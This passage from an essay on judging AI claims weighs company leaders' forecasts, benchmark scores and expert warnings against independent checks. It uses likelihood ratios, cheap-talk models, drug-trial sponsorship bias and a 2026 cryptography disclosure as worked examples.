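His choice of questions matters more. Test scores, time horizons and revenue have grown very quickly, while output and employment have barely moved so far. Most forecasters expected this, including Todd, who had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". A scorecard with more questions about jobs would have made the cautious forecasters look better and some company leaders worse.

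The groups were also judged on different kinds of predictions. Superforecasters gave numerical answers to precisely worded questions, while executives made remarks in interviews that someone has to interpret before scoring. "Only a little" understates the error, too. A project that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as promised. That delay is small compared with a forecast that was wrong by decades, but it would matter to a customer who had planned around six months.

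### What people say when somebody asks them

The panel Todd joined was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI passed both scores four years early.

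Murphy and colleagues stressed that the experts forecast much slower progress than company leaders, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the experts gave the leaders' timeline only a 23% chance. The experts had answered a slightly different question, which was whether panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers. Nobody can score this forecast until 2030.

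The panel provides a fairly direct test of whether working for the industry inflates forecasts. If it does, panelists from industry should have expected faster progress than computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

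I would expect more than that if a job in the industry had a large effect on belief.

But the groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Many people who work in industry also own no shares in an AI lab. The panelists were answering a survey, where a bold forecast doesn't attract funding, and an employee could give a sober answer there and a more exciting one to investors.

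An older tournament shows the same ordering as Todd's scorecard. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about a range of global risks and technologies. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the first results three years later, found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

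Forecasters have since adjusted their predictions, but not always by enough. In a survey that opened on 20 April, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

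People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were somewhat too optimistic about a test of fixing real software bugs (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion.

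The hacking forecast was wrong partly because people were reasoning about incentives. Many respondents thought labs would avoid reporting high scores on a test that made their models look dangerous, but the labs reported them.

### What people volunteer

On the forum LessWrong, jessicata found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, nearly the opposite of Todd's conclusion. Of the 11 predictions she graded, one was correct and one partly correct. The other nine were false or probably false, and eight of those were overestimates. For example, one anonymous account predicted a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model scored 37.2%.

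She warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Michie's 1972 poll differed from the published forecasts of its time for much the same reason. Results also depend on when predictions are graded. In one of her failed predictions, she gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. AI seems to have solved one about nine months after that deadline.

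Several people who predicted faster AI progress than occurred had no AI company to promote. The clearest case is *AI 2027*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI critic who left the company in 2024. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 months. This is within the range Todd gives for company leaders, so people can be too early by that much without a financial stake. Boldness may explain a good part of the leaders' error, and they would probably be bold in any job.

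### Three dated claims

The deadline for Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months passed in September 2025. One member of the institute's expert panel called the forecast "a fantastic dud", and jessicata judged it "false in the relevant sense". She argued that counting every line of code in the world would be pointless because a trivial script can generate any number of lines. She thought a better measure was the code that large technology companies adopt, and that AI's share of it was below 90%. When a commenter asked whether Amodei had meant lines of code, someone linked to an assessment that the claim was false by that measure even at Anthropic, and the commenter agreed that Amodei was probably wrong.

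Amodei had an obvious interest in the claim because Anthropic sells coding tools. He was wrong about the date but closer to right about the direction, judging by what Anthropic later told investors about its code.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. jessicata marked a version of this forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. A model can beat nearly everyone at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Musk extended his deadline before it had passed, saying during 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". This looks more like exaggeration or motivated belief than learning from a mistake.

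AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts both forecasts as misses. It had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct. That prediction, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns against AI rather than selling it. But five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a success rate, and the results depend on the grading rules. The ledger marks Geoffrey Hinton wrong for saying in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, on the grounds that the number of American radiologists grew. That growth shows he was wrong to say hospitals should stop training radiologists, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the software read scans.

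A forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who invests in AI companies, fared much better. In July 2025 he said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most specialists would have agreed with Marcus. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. The median member of the institute's panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

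In September 2026 OpenAI published an apparently correct solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Schmidt's year ended in July, so he was off by about two months, whereas the median researcher in the survey was off by about 28 years if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up.

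Dismissing Schmidt's forecast because of his investments would have been a serious mistake, but it is only one forecast. If enough investors make bold predictions, a few will come true even if none of the investors knows anything special, and people remember the correct ones. Marcus has also made correct predictions. For example, jessicata graded as correct his prediction that no single system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

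The deadlines for the largest claims haven't passed yet. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Sam Altman expected AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A good record on mathematics tests is some evidence about the AGI forecasts but very little about the unemployment forecast, which also depends on how quickly employers change.

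### Reported scores and independent reruns

A forecast can fail through bad luck, but a company that publishes a test score is reporting something it has already measured. If the company inflated the score, an independent tester should get a lower one.

The best-known dispute concerned OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, when every available model scored below 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got around 10%. BusinessGhana reported that Chen's figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the public version. OpenAI's original results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and Epoch had used different settings and a newer edition of the test. So OpenAI hadn't made up its figure, but it had announced the more flattering of its two results. The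 Decoder notes that OpenAI had also secretly funded FrontierMath's development, though Epoch still published the lower score.

Gaps of this size seem unusual for models that anyone can test. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight developers' top models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
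|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The Mistral score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed, so only seven of the scores are self-reported. Six of those seven are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is about 1.1 points, or roughly two questions out of 198. If companies had no bias, six or more of the seven would be higher than Epoch's about 6% of the time. There may be a slight upward bias, but it is too small to change anyone's view of a model.

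*How We Built This* describes a larger project that matched developers' scores with independent ones for the same model and test, using data up to March 2026. It found even less difference, with developers' scores typically about 0.2 points higher. The project's own audit identified 27 problems with its methods, and only 15 tests had enough matched scores to use.

Neither comparison can show whether a company trained its model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, because doing so would raise the company's score and the independent tester's score equally. A small gap therefore shows that companies report their results fairly accurately, but not that the results reflect how useful the model is.

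Large gaps can also arise without any dishonesty. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the difference to test settings. On tests where a model works through a long task, scores also depend heavily on the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Changing only that software moved GPT-5's score on a bug-fixing test by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. A company's number will tend to be higher because the company looks for the settings that suit its own model, while an independent tester often uses the same settings for every model.

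Independent testers also disagree with one another. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on a general-knowledge test when Hugging Face ran the test and 61.8% when Arcadia Impact did. Neither organisation made the model. Of 5,079 published results on that test, 98% lacked the details needed to verify them.

Most claims never get an independent check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, developers had copied at least some rival models' scores from other reports instead of rerunning the tests. A developer can make its model look better this way without changing that model's own score, and comparisons of matched scores wouldn't reveal it.

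### How large the bias is

The measured bias depends heavily on how easily an outsider can check the claim.

| Kind of claim | Measured bias | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | About 0 to 1 percentage point too high | Fairly good for a few popular tests |
| Scores of unreleased models | 15 points too high in the o3 case | A single case |
| Leaders' forecasts for the next year or two | Up to three times as long as promised | Rough, and dependent on how one reads their remarks |
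| Leaders' forecasts of AGI and mass unemployment | Unknown | Almost none, because the dates haven't arrived |

This is roughly the pattern to expect if incentives encourage exaggeration and the risk of exposure restrains it, but honest people would also produce it, since the future is harder to describe than a finished test. The comparison with *AI 2027* suggests that money explains only part of the leaders' optimism about dates. None of these figures alone shows how much to discount a claim, because that also depends on what the same speaker would have said if the claim were false.

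The averages hide wide differences between speakers. Todd's rule would have worked well for Schmidt's predictions and tolerably for Amodei's. Musk moved his deadline before it arrived, and applying the rule to his prediction would only have given a later date that was also wrong.

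## How much to discount a claim from an interested source

Suppose an AI company announces that its unreleased model can do a month of a skilled programmer's work unaided. How far a listener should believe this depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the announcement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the announcement provides no evidence, because the company would be just as likely to make it either way.

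Suppose the listener thinks 20 in every 100 claims this bold are true, which gives a prior (the estimate before anyone speaks) of 20%. A disinterested expert who has examined the model would assert a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.1, since experts sometimes make mistakes and often keep quiet. The company would assert a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.8. Over 100 such claims, the listener would find the following.

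| Source | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | Chance of truth if the source asserts it | Chance of truth if the source doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% |
| Company | 19 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 23% | 6% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The expert's ratio of 6 turns those odds into 6 to 4, or 60%. The company's ratio of about 1.19 turns the same 1 to 4 odds into 1.19 to 4, or about 23%.

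The company's claim is therefore almost no evidence here, but it still doesn't push the estimate below 20%. It would do so only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. This could happen, for instance, if a company hid its real breakthroughs from regulators and boasted only about imaginary ones, but that isn't what people usually mean by hype. Discounting a claim for ordinary eagerness, however heavily, only returns the listener to the prior.

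Silence is much more informative than an assertion. The company stays quiet about only 17 of the 100 claims, and one of those is true. Even a listener who ignores what the company says should therefore lower the estimate to about 6% if the company passed up a good opportunity to make the claim, or made it and then retracted it.

The size of the discount depends mostly on the 0.8. If the company would make the claim only 40% of the time when it was false, its word would raise the estimate to 37%. At 10% it would raise it to 70%, which is more than the expert's word does, because the company rarely keeps quiet about a success. So it isn't enough to establish that a speaker has an incentive. The listener also needs to know how often that speaker would make this kind of claim if it were false, and a good guess has to come from the speaker's record and from whatever would happen to the speaker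 if someone found out. (For a dated forecast, it may be simpler to correct the date, using the delays measured in the previous section.)

### What a motive does and doesn't show

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. A circumstantial ad hominem is a version aimed at the speaker's interests, such as concluding that a company's claim is false because the company benefits when people believe it. In the example, this inference looks reasonable because the listener already doubted the claim. The listener thinks it is 77% likely to be false after hearing the company, but almost all of that doubt was there before the company spoke. If the listener had initially thought the claim 80% likely to be true, the same announcement would have raised that to 83%, and someone who inferred falsehood from the motive would have been badly wrong.

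The same goes for Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians. His investments were a reason not to raise one's estimate of its likelihood much when he made it, but not a reason to lower that estimate.

A listener can also easily count one suspicion twice, for example by setting the prior at 20% because AI companies exaggerate, then cutting the estimate further because the announcement comes from an AI company. The prior should come from other evidence, such as how fast models have been improving and what independent testers have measured.

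The suspicion is partly right, because the reliability of testimony depends on who gives it. A company's incentives matter when it asks people to take its word, but if it gives an argument or a proof, they can examine that instead. Joseph Weizenbaum's readers had good reason to remember Edward Feigenbaum's two companies when Feigenbaum told them how dangerous Japan was. But the companies had no bearing on whether John von Neumann had published the "long argument" that Feigenbaum cited, and anyone could look for it in a library.

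This arithmetic does not depend on whether the speaker is lying. A founder who has talked herself into believing her forecast may be just as likely to assert it when it is false as one who knows better, and if so, the likelihood ratio is the same. This is useful because strategic exaggeration and motivated belief are hard to tell apart.

### Cheap talk and claims that can be checked

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender talking to a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and talk can convey more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

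In a simple case, a laboratory knows what percentage of a job its system can do, and an investor thinks every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The investor wants to know the true figure, but the laboratory wants the investor to believe a figure 10 points too high. If the investor believed exact figures, the laboratory would always add 10, so the investor can't believe them. The most informative arrangement in which the laboratory has no reason to misreport has two messages, "low" for anything below 30% and "high" for anything above it. The investor then assumes the middle of the range, 15% for "low" and 65% for "high".

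A laboratory whose true figure is 30% would like the investor to believe 40%, but saying "low" or "high" would leave the investor's estimate 25 points away from that in either case. The laboratory prefers to say "low" when the true figure is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about the range. If it wanted to add only 2 points to the investor's estimate, it could truthfully distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted to add 25 or more, the investor could learn nothing from its claims.

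The investor in this model is not misled on average, and the laboratory's bias hurts the laboratory itself. Sobel and Crawford show that, before learning the facts, both sides would prefer the arrangement with the most ranges. An honest laboratory with a 90% system can't convince the investor, because a laboratory with a 50% system would make the same claim.

A company selling shares is arguably in a worse position than this laboratory, because it gains from a higher valuation whether or not its claims are true. It would have reason to make any claim that raised its valuation, and investors who understood this would ignore such claims. Real investors don't always reason this way, which is one reason hype can be profitable. The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, which is much more realistic for a laboratory reporting a test than for an executive forecasting AGI.

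Talk becomes more informative when faking some of it would hurt the speaker. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended the model to a sender who can both talk freely and send a second kind of message, which the sender loses something by falsifying. An AI company can send several messages of the second kind, including what it writes in a prospectus, where it is liable for false statements, and what it spends its own money on.

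Self-interest makes cheap talk worthless, but it can lead a source to reveal the truth when listeners can check its claims. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove what they say and can hide information but not fake it. Suppose many companies each have a test score, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its true score or keep quiet. If buyers assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the companies with the worst scores have nothing to gain by publishing.

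This is also the main case where an assertion can reasonably lower a listener's estimate. If a company could easily prove its claim but only repeats it, the listener learns that the proof is missing. This reasoning holds only if buyers know that the score exists and the company has no other reason to withhold it. Both conditions often fail for AI. Outsiders don't know which tests a company has run on an unreleased model, and the company may withhold results to protect a trade secret or, as in the cryptography case below, the public.

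### Forecasts, private measurements and public demonstrations

The discount should therefore depend on what kind of claim it is.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who could catch a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI will write 90% of code within six months | Everyone, but only after the date |
| Private measurement | An unreleased model's test score | Staff, regulators and courts; outsiders if the model comes out |
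| Public demonstration | A released model or a published proof | Any competent outsider, straight away |

Forecasts deserve the heaviest discount. Nobody can refute a forecast when the speaker makes it, the law protects it, and no settled fact contradicts a speaker who wants to believe it.

Someone who reports a private measurement knows the true result. Making up a figure would be a lie that employees could expose, so it should be rare. Choosing a flattering figure is much easier. For example, OpenAI's early score for o3 was apparently a real result, but from a version that used more computing power than the one it later released.

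A public demonstration lets people see whether a system works without having to trust the speaker. The speaker's motive still affects the choice of what to demonstrate. DARPA's autonomous vehicle did follow a road in May 1985, but that was little evidence that it could drive across open country.

Company announcements often mix all three kinds of claim. A launch might include a product anyone can try, a figure for how much work the product does inside the company, and a prediction about next year, and each part needs its own discount.

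### How much sponsorship changes drug trials

Researchers have measured this kind of bias most thoroughly in medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often. The evidence was of moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

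The 1.27 compares two kinds of source, not true claims with false ones, so it isn't a likelihood ratio, and turning it into a discount takes some assumptions. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Half of independent trials would be favourable, so 63.5% of sponsored ones would be. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, a favourable sponsored trial raises the probability to 63%. If they are split equally between drugs that work and drugs that don't, it raises the probability to about 74%. Either way, a favourable sponsored trial is weaker evidence than an independent one, but it is still evidence that the drug works.

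Companies might also sponsor trials of better drugs, in which case some of the 1.27 wouldn't be bias. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three that others funded. Across the data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

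Most of this gap arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Among the trial features she could observe, she found no evidence that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to suit their drugs. The bias was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Lundh and colleagues likewise found that the standard checks on a study's methods didn't account for the bias. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

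Such selection can make a favourable result very weak evidence. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These rates are higher than for trials in general, because successful trials attract more citations. But a reader who already expects a favourable result about nine times in ten shouldn't change their mind much when they see one.

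Selective publication probably works the same way in AI. Drug companies mostly didn't need to falsify anything, because they could run honest trials and publish only the ones they liked. An AI company can do the same with test scores, demonstrations and customer stories, and each published item could survive an independent check. Registration might also work for AI. If a company announced before training a model which tests it would report, outsiders would notice any that were missing.

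The 1.27 figure from drug trials can't be applied to claims about AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most reports of trials declare their funding and that trials in one area are often similar enough to pool, which let researchers compare more than 8,000 of them for the 2017 review. Statements about AGI can't be compared this way. Few disinterested groups can train a leading model, so there is rarely an unsponsored version of the same claim. Drug trials are also measurements made under rules, and no similar rules apply to an interview about the next five years. If bias survives in randomised, blinded trials, AI forecasts probably have at least as much of it, but the drug evidence can't show how much more.

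### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Two sets of findings that became public within a week of each other show how much the right discount depends on whether outsiders can check a claim. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, which would need a quantum computer, on the kind of encryption meant to replace today's. Anyone with the training could read it, so two outsiders could judge its importance without considering what Anthropic stood to gain. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), called the result extremely interesting academically but of little immediate use without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thought it had received more attention than it deserved.

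The other discovery concerned cryptography that now protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and that they had told the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies benefit if investors think their unreleased models are extraordinary, and outsiders couldn't repeat the private tests behind the claim.

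If nobody else had commented, a sceptic might have applied the harsh discount from the start of this section and raised their estimate from 20% to 23%. That discount would probably have been too large. A company that falsely claims to have reported something to the government can expect the government to contradict it, so such a claim is much less likely to be false than an ordinary boast.

But governments had already commented. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December that three American agencies had described disclosures by AI companies affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic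 research*.

Suppose an agency that had seen the details would confirm a real weakness with probability 0.6 and a spurious one with probability 0.03. Its confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the sceptic's 23% to about 86%. If the companies had never issued their statement, the same confirmation would have raised the original 20% to 83%. Once a competent outsider has confirmed the claim, ignoring the companies' statement entirely changes the result by only three points, so there is mostly no need to argue about their motives.

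The confirmation has its own weaknesses. Whitehouse spoke two days before the joint statement and referred questions about who had made the discovery to America's National Security Agency (NSA). The claim that the American announcement had referred to the companies' findings came from the companies themselves. The NCSC had also learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse's reported remarks don't establish that British cryptographers checked it themselves. If the NCSC only passed on the NSA's judgement, its confirmation isn't independent evidence.

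The agencies also have some interest in the claim, because both want organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that the British deadlines "aren't optional". If that interest raised the chance of a false confirmation from 0.03 to 0.15, the sceptic's probability would end up at only 54%. This seems too pessimistic. The NSA employs expert cryptographers, and it told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up an expensive change, which it would have little reason to do because of a company's publicity. The evidence that there is a real discovery is about as strong as it can be without publication.

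The discount still applies to claims about how serious the weaknesses are. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the stronger options that the guidance still allowed were already in the agency's earlier advice. Bellovin took the continued approval of RSA, an older method, as a sign that AI had made no progress against it. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves.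 Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Anthropic and OpenAI also do not say how much of the work their models did. Finding weaknesses "while testing unreleased models" could mean that a model produced the attack alone or that it was a very good assistant to a team of cryptographers, and the difference matters a lot to anyone valuing the companies.

Withholding the methods shouldn't count for or against the companies. Publishing them could help attackers, but a company with a weaker result could give the same reason. If the weakness is practical to exploit, the companies may be able to prove that the attack works without revealing how, by asking independent cryptographers to choose a public key and then publishing the matching secret key. If the weakness only makes the calculation easier but still infeasible, they couldn't demonstrate it this way, and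 outside experts would have to examine the method in confidence.

The companies did offer one piece of evidence that is hard to fake. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their plans to replace their own vulnerable encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Quantum computers would have made this work necessary eventually, so only the earlier date counts as evidence, and so far the companies have only promised to meet it. Outsiders can check part of the work when the date comes, because anyone who connects to a server can find out which kinds of encryption it accepts.

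## What follows for people without a stake

A retired professor who agrees with an AI company has nothing to sell, so the reason to heavily discount the company's claims doesn't automatically apply to hers. Her agreement adds less evidence the more likely she would have been to agree even if the company had been wrong.

In the earlier example, the company with the unreleased model asserts 19 true claims for every 64 false ones, so any one claim has about a 23% chance of being true. A disinterested expert then examines the model and agrees with the claim. If she agrees with 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, she would back 11.4 of the 19 and 6.4 of the 64. Her agreement raises the chance that the claim is true to 11.4 out of 17.8, or 64%.

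Suppose instead there is an even chance that she examined nothing and agrees with everything the company asserts. Her probability of agreeing is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. She would back 15.2 of the 19 true claims and 35.2 of the 64 false ones, so the estimate rises only to about 30%.

A company's incentives can affect people who own no shares in it if they rely on its information. Indirect payment might also make an expert more willing to accept false claims. Experts can also belong to the same social circle as the company's staff and form their opinions together.

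| What the listener suspects | Estimate if one expert agrees | If two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each expert checked separately | 64% | 91% |
| Reliance: an even chance, for each expert, of merely repeating the company | 30% | 39% |
| Indirect payment: each accepts 20% of false claims instead of 10% | 47% | 73% |
| Social circle: an even chance that everyone in it is repeating the company | 30% | 29% |

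In the last row, the second expert's agreement slightly lowers the estimate, because people who repeat a claim are more likely to all agree than people who check it. If a hundred friends all agreed, the listener's estimate would still be 23%, the same as after the company's own announcement.

An expert who rejects the claim, by contrast, must have examined it, because someone who only repeats the company never contradicts it. Her rejection lowers the listener's estimate that the claim is true to about 12%, whether or not the listener had suspected her of repeating the company.

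### Professors and former employees

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about its dangers. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that depends on donors who share his concerns. Neither sells a leading model or routinely works with unreleased ones.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from Hinton (10% to 20%) and Bengio (20%), which are close to Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%. The similarity doesn't mean that Hinton and Bengio got their views from Amodei. They argue mostly from published research and general reasoning, which anyone can examine, so they don't much need the companies' private information. Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Hinton said superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody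 knew how to control it.

Hinton and Bengio have other incentives. A warning from a founder of the field attracts attention, and it may be pleasant to believe that one's life's work will decide the future of humanity. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has the same incentives to think AI momentous, and he puts the risk below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Hinton does. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for permanent loss of control, so they aren't strictly comparable. Eminence and independence evidently don't settle the question. Hinton and Bengio have been colleagues for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

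Former lab employees have seen unreleased systems, and some, like Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up equity or risked losing it. This makes them unusually good witnesses to what people inside the companies think. But their knowledge goes out of date within months, and they aren't a random sample, because someone who thinks the company is handling the danger well has no reason to resign in public. Giving up money shows that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right, and Kokotajlo's scenario predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

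### Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then worked on safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

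The lectures' sponsors included the insurer Manulife and the telecommunications company TELUS, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, so no AI lab appears to have paid for the warning. But in September Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, and his advice would be unlikely to please investors. He wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he admits that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

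Christiano's earlier estimates of the risk, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), were lower, at 4% over one year and 15% over three. The one-year figure more than doubled in about two months. The three-year figure may have risen much less than it seems, because 15% was his overall estimate, while his later coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down.

To explain the change, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, which tests AI models. Mathematicians can check the results without trusting anyone. The METR finding is harder to treat as separate evidence, because METR began as part of Christiano's research centre and worked from Anthropic's own records. A listener may hear from Anthropic, METR and Christiano that AI is speeding up AI research, but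 much of what the three know comes from Anthropic's records.

### Surveys and superforecasters

Surveys include people who would never lecture about extinction. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a talk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a similar question beforehand. People who come to hear about AI risk are probably already much more worried than average.

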